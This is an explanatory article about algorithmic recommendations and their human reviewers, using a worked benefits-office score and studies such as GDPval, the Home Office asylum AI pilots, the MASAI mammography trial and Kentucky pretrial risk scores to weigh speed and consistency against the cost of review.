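# Algorithmic assessments and the people who review them: speed, consistency and the difficulty of checking

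## How an algorithmic assessment is made and passed to a reviewer

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computed rule or model to assess or decide a case, whether or not a person then reviews the result. The case may be a benefits claim, a job application, a patient or a defendant awaiting trial. Often a person, called the reviewer, receives the computer's output and must accept, change or reject it. The output the reviewer receives is called the recommendation, and it may be a score, a category, a written summary or a proposed decision. Algorithmic recommendations are already in ordinary use. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* lists physicians, public sector workers and human resources managers among those who use them to decide on healthcare coverage, benefits and employment.

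The simplest systems contain no artificial intelligence. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture he gave as a UK Supreme Court justice, Lord Sales (2025) gives the example of a computerised decision tree that takes an official through a case in stages. People wrote every branch of the tree, so anyone can find the branch that produced the answer. To build a trained model, engineers instead feed a program thousands of old files with known outcomes, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its output fits those outcomes. In older statistical models, Sales notes, people pick the variables and can see how much each one contributed. Learning algorithms find their own patterns and do not tie a result to particular variables.

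A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can summarize a claimant's letters and bank statements in half a page for the reviewer. Even if the summary gives no score and recommends no outcome, it affects the result, because a reviewer who reads only the summary bases the decision on the facts the model included.

Unlike a decision, a recommendation takes effect only if somebody adopts it, but in practice the difference is often unclear. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes how Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could override the recommended category, but they had heavy workloads and little training. Some local managers also discouraged overrides,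 and where managers forbade them, the algorithm's recommendation was in practice final.

### A score, step by step

Imagine a benefits office that pays a hardship allowance to people who cannot meet their housing costs. No document in a claimant's file states whether the household is in hardship, so the office settles on three facts that it can check, each of them true or false. It gives each fact a weight, the number that sets how much one piece of information counts:

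- rent takes more than half of the household's income: 3 points
- a dependent child lives in the household: 2 points
- savings are below £1,000: 2 points

The score is S = 3r + 2c + 2s, where r, c and s are each 1 if the corresponding fact is true and 0 if it is false. The office chooses a threshold of 5. The system recommends an award if the score is 5 or higher and a refusal if it is lower.

One claimant pays a high rent, has a child and holds £3,000 in savings. Her score is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, and the system recommends an award. Another spends 45% of her income on rent, has a child and has almost no savings. Her score is 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, and the system recommends a refusal. If the weight for a child is raised from 2 to 3, the second claimant scores 5 and the system recommends an award, even though her circumstances are the same.

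The original weights also create an unwritten rule that a household can't pass, however poor it is, unless its rent is at least half of its income. Without the points for high rent, the most it can score is 4. A reviewer who receives only "4, refuse" has no way to know this.

Policy staff choose the numbers in a hand-built score like this one, while the weights in a statistical score come from data. One statistical score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use for people awaiting trial. According to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, the philanthropy Arnold Ventures built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. The PSA uses nine factors to estimate the likelihood of three outcomes: a missed court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence. *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), which the philanthropy published under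 its earlier name, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, explains that each factor earns points based on how strongly it is related to the outcome. The raw totals for missed court dates and new arrests are then converted to scales from one to six, and the total for violence becomes a flag that is either present or absent.

However, much of such a tool comes from human decisions rather than data. People chose which three outcomes to predict, and they also decide what a score of four should lead to. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, guidance from an American project on pretrial policy, tells courts to use a locally developed matrix that links scores to conditions of release, so the same score can have different consequences in two counties. The *PSA Scoring App* automatically computes the scores, applies the local matrix and prepares a report. But APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) states that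 the tool "does not replace judicial discretion" and that judges weigh its results along with other information.

People therefore make value judgements at several points, usually all before a reviewer is involved. In *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that people choose a system's design, its training data and the question it answers. They also note that algorithms rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the organisation wants to know, and that a proxy can be mistaken, value-laden or even illegal. High rent as a stand-in for hardship is one such proxy. Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that an algorithm can be used to predict whether a defendant will offend again, but cannot determine how much that prediction should count in the sentence.

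The threshold raises the same difficulty. The benefits office might learn from good data that rent predicts eviction better than savings do, but however much data it has, it must still choose whether to err towards paying people who do not qualify or towards refusing people who do. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 means refusing fewer people who qualify but paying more people who do not.

### Where the reviewer stands

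A person can take part before the algorithm, in parallel with it, after it on every case, or after it on selected cases only. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the effectiveness of human oversight depends on the set-up, and that some failures are outside the person's control. "Human in the loop", the usual phrase for a person who takes part in an algorithmic decision, doesn't specify the set-up. Even whether anyone is in the loop depends on how the task is defined, which Crootof and colleagues illustrate with a lift. If the task is moving the car to a requested floor, no human is involved any more, but if it includes choosing the floor, the passenger makes most of the decisions.

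In some workflows, the reviewer makes a provisional assessment before seeing the algorithm's recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls this the human-first workflow and cites findings that it reduces over-reliance on erroneous recommendations. It also cautions that experts may use such systems differently from laypeople, so these findings may not apply to a trained claims assessor. The workflow's drawback is that someone has to assess the case from scratch.

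In the parallel arrangement, the person and the algorithm assess the same case separately, and the office compares their answers. It closes the case if they agree and sends it to a third party if they don't. The person never sees the algorithm's recommendation, so it can't influence their assessment. Because this arrangement also requires a full human assessment of each case, it is better suited to testing a system than to saving staff time.

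In an AI-first workflow, the reviewer receives the algorithm's recommendation first, then accepts or rejects it. *From Evidence to Decision* reports that people working this way are faster and feel more confident. Confidence is not evidence of accuracy, and a confident reviewer may simply be agreeing with the algorithm. Organisations that want both speed and human review of every case will tend to adopt this workflow.

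Reviewing only selected cases saves the most labour, but the results depend on who selects them, and this may be the algorithm itself. *A Survey on Human-AI Collaboration with Large Foundation Models* (2024) describes systems that flag their own uncertainty and hand the case to a person. It lists the risks that the handoff can come too late, too often, or when the person is unprepared. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare claim in which income records conflict with the income that the claimant declared, which a good system should pass to a person. But the EDPS warns that many systems cannot reliably detect when a case is beyond their competence, and that a system with no explicit way to escalate cases may carry on even when its uncertainty is high.

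The people affected can instead choose which decisions are reviewed, by appealing them. Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023), in *How AI can Learn from the Law*, propose that human experts review algorithmic decisions through an appeals process, much as higher courts do. This spares reviewers the easy cases, but mistakes that nobody appeals go uncorrected, including those that favour the applicant, who has no reason to complain. The reviewer's place in the process also matters in law, because some rules depend on meaningful human involvement, which means that a person took a real part in the decision.

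### The promise and the warning

In the main argument over these systems, some people say that algorithms make assessment faster and more uniform, and others say that algorithms leave the reviewer with a new and harder job.

Governments argue that automation can speed up their decisions and save money. Sales quotes Keir Starmer making this argument as prime minister in January 2025, and the UK technology secretary complaining that a typical housing development application generates 4,000 pages of documents and can take 18 months. Sales himself lists speed, lower labour costs and uniformity among the benefits. In immigration or social welfare, no official could check a decision against all the earlier ones, but an automated system can apply the same rule to each case.

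Employers have a similar interest. Crootof and colleagues cite Ifeoma Ajunwa, a legal scholar skeptical of the technology, who calls automated hiring a cost-saving measure. Some academics also favor algorithms for their uniformity. Solove and Matsumi quote Cass Sunstein, with whom they disagree, as arguing that algorithms can eliminate noise, the unwanted variation between assessments of the same case.

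A ministerial speech is a forecast, and the machine's part of the work can go as forecast without the whole process getting any quicker. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) gives the example of COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants that is produced instantly, but only once somebody has completed a long written survey. Susser writes that such speed can lead to "displacement", which means that burdens shift from one part of the decision process to another. Review is an obvious place for them to shift to.

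The second half of the claim comes from legal scholars and from human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines. In a passage of *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the EDPS quotes, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 40 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded from the evidence that people are unable to perform the functions the policies require. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

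In the best-known version of the warning, Crootof and colleagues write that a hybrid of human and machine can "all too easily foster the worst of both worlds". Ideally, the algorithm would resolve the easy cases quickly and leave people time for the hard ones. But slow human review can hold up a fast algorithm, human bias can make its consistent results inconsistent, and the algorithm's pace and inflexibility can prevent people from making an informed decision that fits the context. In the benefits office, this would mean that claims queue for a reviewer, that two reviewers treat the same score of 4 differently, and that both have too little time to notice the medical bills that the score leaves out.

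The paper supports this with Green's catalogue of failures and with accidents such as the Boeing 737 Max crashes. These examples show that the bad combination can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary paperwork. The paper explicitly argues neither for nor against handing decisions to algorithms.

### The benefits office in figures

We need numbers to see whether the promise holds despite the warning. The figures used here for the benefits office are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

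The office receives 10,000 claims a month. An assessor working unaided needs 60 minutes for each. With the algorithm, a clerk spends 5 minutes preparing the claim. The algorithm then makes a recommendation, and a reviewer, who sees every case, spends 15 minutes on it.

The error rate is the share of recommendations that are wrong. Here it is 5%, or 500 claims a month. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer flags, here 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer flags as wrong, here 5%.

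| Recommendation | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Correct | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| All | 775 | 9,225 | 10,000 |

Neither rate means much alone. For example, a reviewer who flagged every recommendation would have a perfect hit rate but would not help separate the wrong ones from the right ones. The 200 wrong recommendations that the reviewer lets through are escaped errors, which are wrong assessments that pass review and take effect.

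Most of the 775 claims in the flagged column had correct recommendations, because the false alarm rate, though only 5%, applies to 9,500 claims. If the office reversed the outcome on all 775, it would correct 300 mistakes and make 475 new ones. Including the 200 errors the reviewer missed, the month would end with 675 wrong results, compared with 500 if nobody had reviewed anything. Flagged claims therefore need a fuller look before anyone overrides the recommendation.

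An assessment is "wrong" here if it differs from the answer that a careful assessor would reach with the whole file and the scheme's rules. Solove and Matsumi observe that whether a person is guilty of a crime can have a correct answer, while the proper length of a sentence may not. Similarly, whether rent takes more than half of a household's income has a correct answer, but whether a family is in hardship may not. A real office would therefore have to decide whose judgement counts as correct before it could measure an error rate.

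## How much time is saved once review is counted

An algorithm can score a benefits claim almost instantly, but the office can't pay or refuse anybody based on the score alone. Preparation and review also take time, and somebody may then have to reassess the claim from the start. "Faster" can therefore mean less time to produce a recommendation or less time to reach a usable decision. A manager can work out how many staff the office needs only from the time to a usable decision.

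### Measures of time and error

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes measures that cover the whole process, from the moment a worker receives a task until the result is ready to use. The first is:

time saved = 1 − (mean assisted time ÷ mean unaided time)

The formula divides one average by the other because averaging the ratios from each case can give a different answer. Suppose a short claim takes 20 minutes unaided and 30 with the algorithm, while a long claim takes 100 minutes unaided and 60 with it. The total falls from 120 minutes to 90, so the office saves 25% of its time. But the ratios of aided to unaided time, 1.5 and 0.6, average 1.05, which would wrongly imply that the work takes 5% longer with the algorithm.

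Counting only the time saved makes careless review look better than careful review. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a financial brief that takes 90 minutes to write without AI. One checks the draft against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, saving 56. The other reads it, likes it and passes it on after six minutes with both errors still in it, saving 84.

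Lijo therefore adds a second measure, the change in escaped errors, which is the share of finished results that are wrong with the algorithm minus the share that are wrong without it. To measure this, an organisation needs auditors who check both kinds of results without knowing which ones involved the algorithm. The change can be negative, because an algorithm may also help people catch their own mistakes.

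If a process saves time and lets through no more errors than before, there is nothing to weigh up. If it saves time and lets through more errors, the two have to be compared, and Lijo does this with a break-even cost:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per case ÷ extra errors per case

The process is worthwhile only if dealing with a missed error later costs less than this. Lijo borrowed the idea from health economics, where analysts divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it produces.

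He applies it to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so using GPT-4 saves time overall only if each extra wrong answer takes less than 11.5 ÷ 0.245, or about 47 minutes, to find and put right. Doing the task properly takes about 38 of those minutes, which leaves about 9 for discovering the mistake and undoing its effects.

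A tool can also improve people's work while slowing them down. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Lijo cites, physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning. A tool like that is worth using only if errors are serious enough to justify the extra time.

### The benefits office, hour by hour

Without the algorithm, the office spends 60 minutes on each of its 10,000 monthly claims, or 10,000 hours in total. With the algorithm, it spends 4,108 hours, a saving of 59%. The clerk's preparation takes 833 hours at five minutes per claim, reviewing every claim takes 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each, and reassessing in full the 775 claims the reviewer flags takes another 775 hours. Counting only the clerk's preparation would put the saving at 92%.

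| What the office does | Hours a month | Time saved | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts every recommendation without review | 833 | 92% | 500 |
| Reviews every claim and reverses all flagged recommendations | 3,333 | 67% | 675 |
| Reviews every claim and reassesses flagged claims in full | 4,108 | 59% | 200 |

The last row assumes that a full reassessment always reaches the right answer. Reversing every flagged recommendation adds more errors than it corrects and takes 2,500 hours more than no review.

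Proper review takes 3,275 hours a month more than no review and removes 300 errors, which is about 11 hours per error. Whether that time is well spent depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong decision are. Reviewers spend 475 of the 775 reassessment hours only confirming that the algorithm was right.

Comparing the reviewed process with unaided work requires knowing how often unaided assessors are wrong. If they never are, which is the assumption least favourable to the algorithm, all 200 errors that escape review are extra. The 5,892 hours saved then give a break-even point of about 29 hours per extra error. If unaided assessors got 1% of claims wrong, only 100 errors would be extra and the break-even point would be 59 hours. At 2%, the algorithm would save time without adding any errors.

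These are hours of staff time. Correcting a mistake might well take the office less than 29 hours, but a family it wrongly refuses could lose its home in the meantime. The calculation leaves out that loss unless the office assigns it a value.

Even if every recommendation were correct and the reviewer never raised a false alarm, each claim would still need five minutes of preparation and 15 of review. A better algorithm could therefore raise the office's speedup from the present 2.4 times to at most 60 ÷ 20 = 3 times. Lijo calls this limit the ceiling and compares it to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

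If engineers halved the algorithm's error rate to 2.5% and the reviewer worked the same way as before, the number of errors missed in review would fall from 200 to 100, but the office would save only another 138 hours. Cutting each review from 15 minutes to ten would save 833 hours, though the reviewer may catch fewer errors when working faster.

### Expert review in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, shows how much a large speed-up can shrink once review is counted. The researchers collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, then asked other experts in the same occupation to compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred its work.

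For the 220 tasks in the published subset, a professional needed 404 minutes on average, and an expert needed 109 minutes to assess a piece of work. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced its version in about four and a half minutes, which is 90 times as fast as the professional. But somebody still has to find out whether the work is any good. In the simplest workflow that the paper considers, an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

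expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × unaided time

For GPT-5, which won 39% of its comparisons, this comes to 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or about 360 minutes. The expert finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. In another workflow, the expert keeps asking for new versions until one is acceptable.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without review | With one try | With repeated tries |
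|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o is the fastest model in the table, yet it would slow an expert down. The expert has to review every draft, and review takes 27% as long as the task itself. A model must therefore produce acceptable work more than 27% of the time to save any time. GPT-4o falls well short of that, and o4-mini barely exceeds it. Review also reduces the savings in money. GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than a professional without review, but 1.18 times cheaper when an expert reviews a single attempt.

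Some of the paper's assumptions put the models at a disadvantage. The paper counts a draft as a failure unless it beats the professional's version, although graders who looked again at the GPT-5 drafts that had lost most often called them acceptable but weaker. It also assumes that the expert throws a failed draft away, but a reviewer might repair it in a few minutes and would probably get faster at reviewing with practice. The calculation also leaves out the time that supervisors spend checking human work.

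Other assumptions make the models look better. GDPval's requests come with all the necessary context, and the formula leaves out the time it takes somebody to gather and write it. The formula also assumes that the reviewer never accepts a bad draft, and it leaves out the damage that the worst failures could do. Graders judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures to be catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

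Because repair time is uncertain, Lijo calculates both extremes. If every failed draft needs a full redo, the speed-up with one try is 1.12. If repairs take no time, it is 404 ÷ 113.5, or 3.56. That upper limit doesn't depend on the model's quality, so it also applies to GPT-5's successors unless experts find a quicker way to review. A model with an 80% win rate that worked at GPT-5's speed would make the expert about 2.1 times as fast. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, which Lijo quotes, advertised a speed-up of roughly 100.

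### The Home Office asylum pilots

GDPval's time savings are calculated, but the UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has timed caseworkers using AI on real cases. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two tools based on language models. One summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can be more than 50 pages long. The other finds and summarises the government's policy information on the claimant's country of origin.

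The Home Office tested the summaries in two offices during 2024, in two eight-week phases. In the first phase, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it.

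The policy search pilot ran in two other offices between October and December 2024. Fifty caseworkers with the tool logged 270 cases, and 30 without it logged 214. The tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while the caseworker wrote the decision.

The two savings come from different staff in different offices, so their total of exactly an hour is not the time saved on one asylum decision. Neither pilot measured how long a whole decision took. Reading transcripts is only part of a caseworker's work, so getting through them 32% faster does not make the whole decision 32% faster.

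The comparison is also fairly weak. The Home Office chose offices that were available, warns that they may not be representative, and does not report assigning caseworkers to groups at random. All of its methods relied on caseworkers' reports about their own work, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took about 19% longer when they could use AI, and Lijo notes that they misjudged their own speed-up by about 40 percentage points. A log filled in for each case is probably more reliable than a general impression, but it still doesn't measure time directly.

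The Home Office reports that the tools made decisions neither better nor worse. It based this on a "dip-sample", a quality check of some of the decisions from each group, which was too small to detect anything but a large effect. If 5% of decisions were unsound without summaries and 7% with them, a study would need about 2,200 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but the whole summary pilot logged only 429.

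Technical specialists also read every summary before any caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. Even after this filtering, 23% of users said they weren't fully confident in the summaries. The summaries gave no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Caseworkers who doubted a sentence had to search for the passage behind it, and some said they saved very little time for that reason.

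The published saving does not appear to include the specialists' work. The 23 minutes is the difference in time spent on transcripts between two groups of caseworkers, and the Home Office gives no figure for the specialists' hours. If 9% of cases save nothing because their summaries are unusable, the average saving drops to about 21 minutes. A specialist who spent 21 minutes checking each summary would cancel that out, and a thorough check means comparing the summary with a transcript that takes a caseworker over an hour to review. The pilots therefore show that filtered summaries save caseworkers' time, but not whether the department saved time overall.

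Caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, according to a Home Office answer to Parliament in April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) points out that the 23 minutes saved are minutes of reading the transcript, and argues that a summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces that reading. This is perhaps too strong, because a caseworker may read a transcript faster after a good introduction, or may use the summary to recall a case instead of rereading the transcript. The evaluation mentions both purposes. Still, the Home Office hasn't shown how much of the saving comes from faster reading and how much from skipped pages.

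Both tools are now in general use. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the Home Office to suspend them, says the policy search was fully rolled out in July 2025 and the summaries in April 2026. The summaries may have been introduced gradually, since a minister's written answer of 28 April, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), described that tool as "not yet fully operational".

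The specialists no longer check every summary. Between April and July 2026 they checked 203, which Open Rights Group estimates at 0.3% of the total. According to Illingworth, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The specialists looked at 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample. Both failure rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the standard may have changed. A live summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or is too inconsistent with the facts. Specialists also score whether it leaves out important facts, but a summary can't fail for a low score on that point.

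The department has kept the tool and dropped most of the checking done in the pilot. This saves the specialists' time, but caseworkers now receive nearly all the bad summaries that specialists would have removed.

The effect on the asylum system as a whole is unclear. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the campaigners' analysis of official data, which found that since April 2026 the number of initial decisions per month has been about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has risen by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of claims can all affect these numbers, so they don't show that the tools slowed anything down, but they also provide no evidence that the minutes saved in the pilots have led to faster decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum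 Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations, which may provide better evidence, and that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for information while planning next year's inspections.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best case that algorithms save time even after review comes from medicine. In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, though most show no sign of cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week in this way. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could identify which images need a second reader.

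Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to mammography screening with AI support or with standard double reading. The final numbers were 53,043 women with AI support and 52,872 with double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sorted the examinations in the AI group by risk. One radiologist read low- or intermediate-risk examinations, and two read high-risk ones. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

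In a trial of AI-supported mammography screening, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Kohli (2026), in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, attributes this figure to the trial's first results, from 2023. Those results covered 80,033 women, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. They called back 2.2% of women for further tests with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that in a later analysis the detection rate was 29% higher with AI, at 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 5.0 without.

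Those results don't show how many cancers the radiologists missed. To estimate that, the researchers had to wait and count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These are the trial's nearest equivalent to escaped errors, although some tumours may have grown only after the screening. The trial's final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the interval cancer rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

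That is 12% lower, or roughly 82 cancers against 93, and chance could explain a gap of this size. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI support was at least acceptably close to double reading, which it was. The trial did not prove that AI support leads to fewer interval cancers. The evidence was firmer that AI support improved sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds. Sensitivity was 73.8% with double reading, as epocrates reports, and about 6.7 points higher with AI. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

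In MASAI, too, the number of readings could fall by at most half, because at least one radiologist reads every examination. The 44% cut is close to that limit and means that only about one examination in eight went to a second reader. The figure covers only reading, and leaves out further tests for women who are called back and the work of installing and maintaining the software.

### Why the savings differ

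The benefits office saves 59% of its time, while the expert in GDPval saves only 11% with one GPT-5 draft. Review takes a similar share of the time needed for the full task, 25% in the office and 27% in GDPval. The savings differ because the office reassesses fewer than 8% of its claims, while the expert redoes 61% of the tasks. If the office had to reassess 61% of its claims, it would need 9,433 hours a month and save less than 6% of its time.

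Reviews also differ in how much of the original evidence the reviewer has to examine. The Home Office requires caseworkers to read everything, whereas a 15-minute review in the benefits office is possible only because the reviewer doesn't study the whole file. If reading the file took 45 minutes and the benefits office required it for every claim, the monthly total would rise to 9,108 hours and the saving would fall to 9%. The reviewer would probably catch more errors, but would still be doing the most time-consuming part of the job.

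MASAI avoided this problem because its savings came from cutting second human readings, which had always been part of the programme, rather than from shortening anyone's review. A radiologist still looked at every woman's images, not just the software's output. The software directed the remaining second readings to the women most likely to have cancer.

One assessor handles each claim at the benefits office, so the office can save time only by replacing that assessor's full assessment with a shorter check. MASAI's software chose which examinations didn't need a second reader. If the office let the algorithm choose claims to skip in the same way, those claims would get no human assessment. MASAI tested a reduction from two readers to one, so its results don't show whether going from one to none would be safe.

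## What becomes more consistent, and what does not

The argument for algorithms rests on consistency as well as speed, because competent people often disagree about the same case. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested this in 2014 and again in 2021 by giving about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*). NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of its submissions, so committees choosing at random would have rejected about three quarters of each other's choices. The real committees agreed more often than that, but a paper's acceptance still depended a good deal on which committee read it.

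A points score gives the same total for the same three facts, whoever is on duty. But two clerks may record those facts differently. If one counts service charges as rent and the other doesn't, a household with a child and almost no savings can score 7 with the first clerk and 4 with the second. Language models add some variation too, since the same model can summarise the same file differently on two runs.

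### Bias, noise and total error

Consistency is worth having only if the consistent answer is close to the right one. Statisticians express the relationship with an identity. Suppose several assessors judge the same case, and each one's error is the difference between their answer and the right answer. Bias is the average of these errors (in this sense the word has nothing to do with prejudice). Noise is the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of how far they typically lie from their own average. Then:

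mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Each assessor's error is the bias plus the difference between that assessor's answer and the average answer. Squaring this sum gives the bias squared, the difference squared and twice the product of the two. Across all assessors, the differences above and below the average cancel out, so the products add up to zero.

Suppose the benefits office also has to set the amount of each allowance, and the right amount for one household is £200 a month. Three assessors would award it £170, £200 and £230. The table compares their awards with those from two possible formulas, each of which always gives the same answer.

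| Method | Award | Bias | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three assessors | £170, £200 or £230 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Formula A | £215 | 15 | 0 | 225 |
| Formula B | £230 | 30 | 0 | 900 |

Formula A never gives the right amount, but its total error is less than half that of the assessors. Formula B is just as consistent, but its total error is larger than theirs. A formula has a smaller total error than the assessors as long as its bias is smaller than their noise, which here is √600, or about £24.50.

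The comparison also depends on which errors the office minds most. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. The assessors are £20 out on average, so a formula with a bias of £22 would do worse than them on average error but better on squared error. Bias also builds up in a budget, while noise cancels out. Over 1,000 such awards, the office would overspend by £15,000 a month with formula A. It would not overspend with the assessors, although they would give two thirds of the families the wrong amount.

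An office has to work out bias case by case, because an average over the whole caseload can hide it. A formula that pays half the claimants £30 too much and the other half £30 too little has an average error of zero, but its mean squared error is 900, the same as formula B's. Similarly, a score that leaves out medical bills is biased against every household that has them, even if it is accurate overall.

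In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that organisations look for bias and overlook noise, although the two contribute equally to mean squared error. Executives at one insurance company expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. In another study the book describes, 208 American federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by nearly four years on average. About half of the variance arose because some judges were harsher overall, and the rest because judges disagreed about which defendants deserved harsher sentences. Judges might differ more or less in real hearings than they did in these cases on paper.

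### Fixed weights against expert judgement

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic argument for formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He separated collecting information from combining it. People may be better at collecting it, since an interviewer can notice that a patient is evasive. But Meehl argued that once the facts are collected, a fixed rule should combine them at least as well as a clinician, who may give the same fact more weight on one day than on another. He later compared the clinician's method to guessing the bill by looking at a full shopping trolley. He found about 20 studies that tested his claim, and in nearly all of them the rule did at least as well as the clinicians.

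William Grove and colleagues tested the argument on a larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), which combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no substantial difference in the other 65. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate. Even more experienced experts did not match the formulas' average accuracy, and experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person. In most of the eight studies where the experts were more accurate, they had information that the formula lacked.

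Almost half of the studies were therefore ties, where a formula's main advantage is that it costs less. The studies also needed an outcome to check predictions against, such as a relapse or a college grade, and the benefits office has no such record of hardship. The meta-analysis compared a formula alone with a person alone, whereas in most public systems a person sees the formula's answer and then makes the decision.

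Meehl himself saw a reason to involve a person. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Organisations let reviewers override recommendations partly to catch cases like this. But overrides can bring back the variation that the score removed, whether or not they make decisions more accurate.

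### One score, different decisions

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to a Minneapolis Fed article on research by its economist Alex Albright, but for decades judges could ignore the scores. A law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider them. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) lists the dozen items that add points, such as 7 for having another case pending and 2 for having no verified local address. A total of up to 5 means low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. The law made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges typically had a few minutes for each case and could depart from the default by giving a reason.

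Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. The Intercept (2020) reports a larger initial effect from Stevenson's research, a 13-point rise in the share of defendants released without having to post bail. The two figures measure different things, since a defendant who can pay bail and go home is released whether or not bail is required. More than half of the larger effect had also disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

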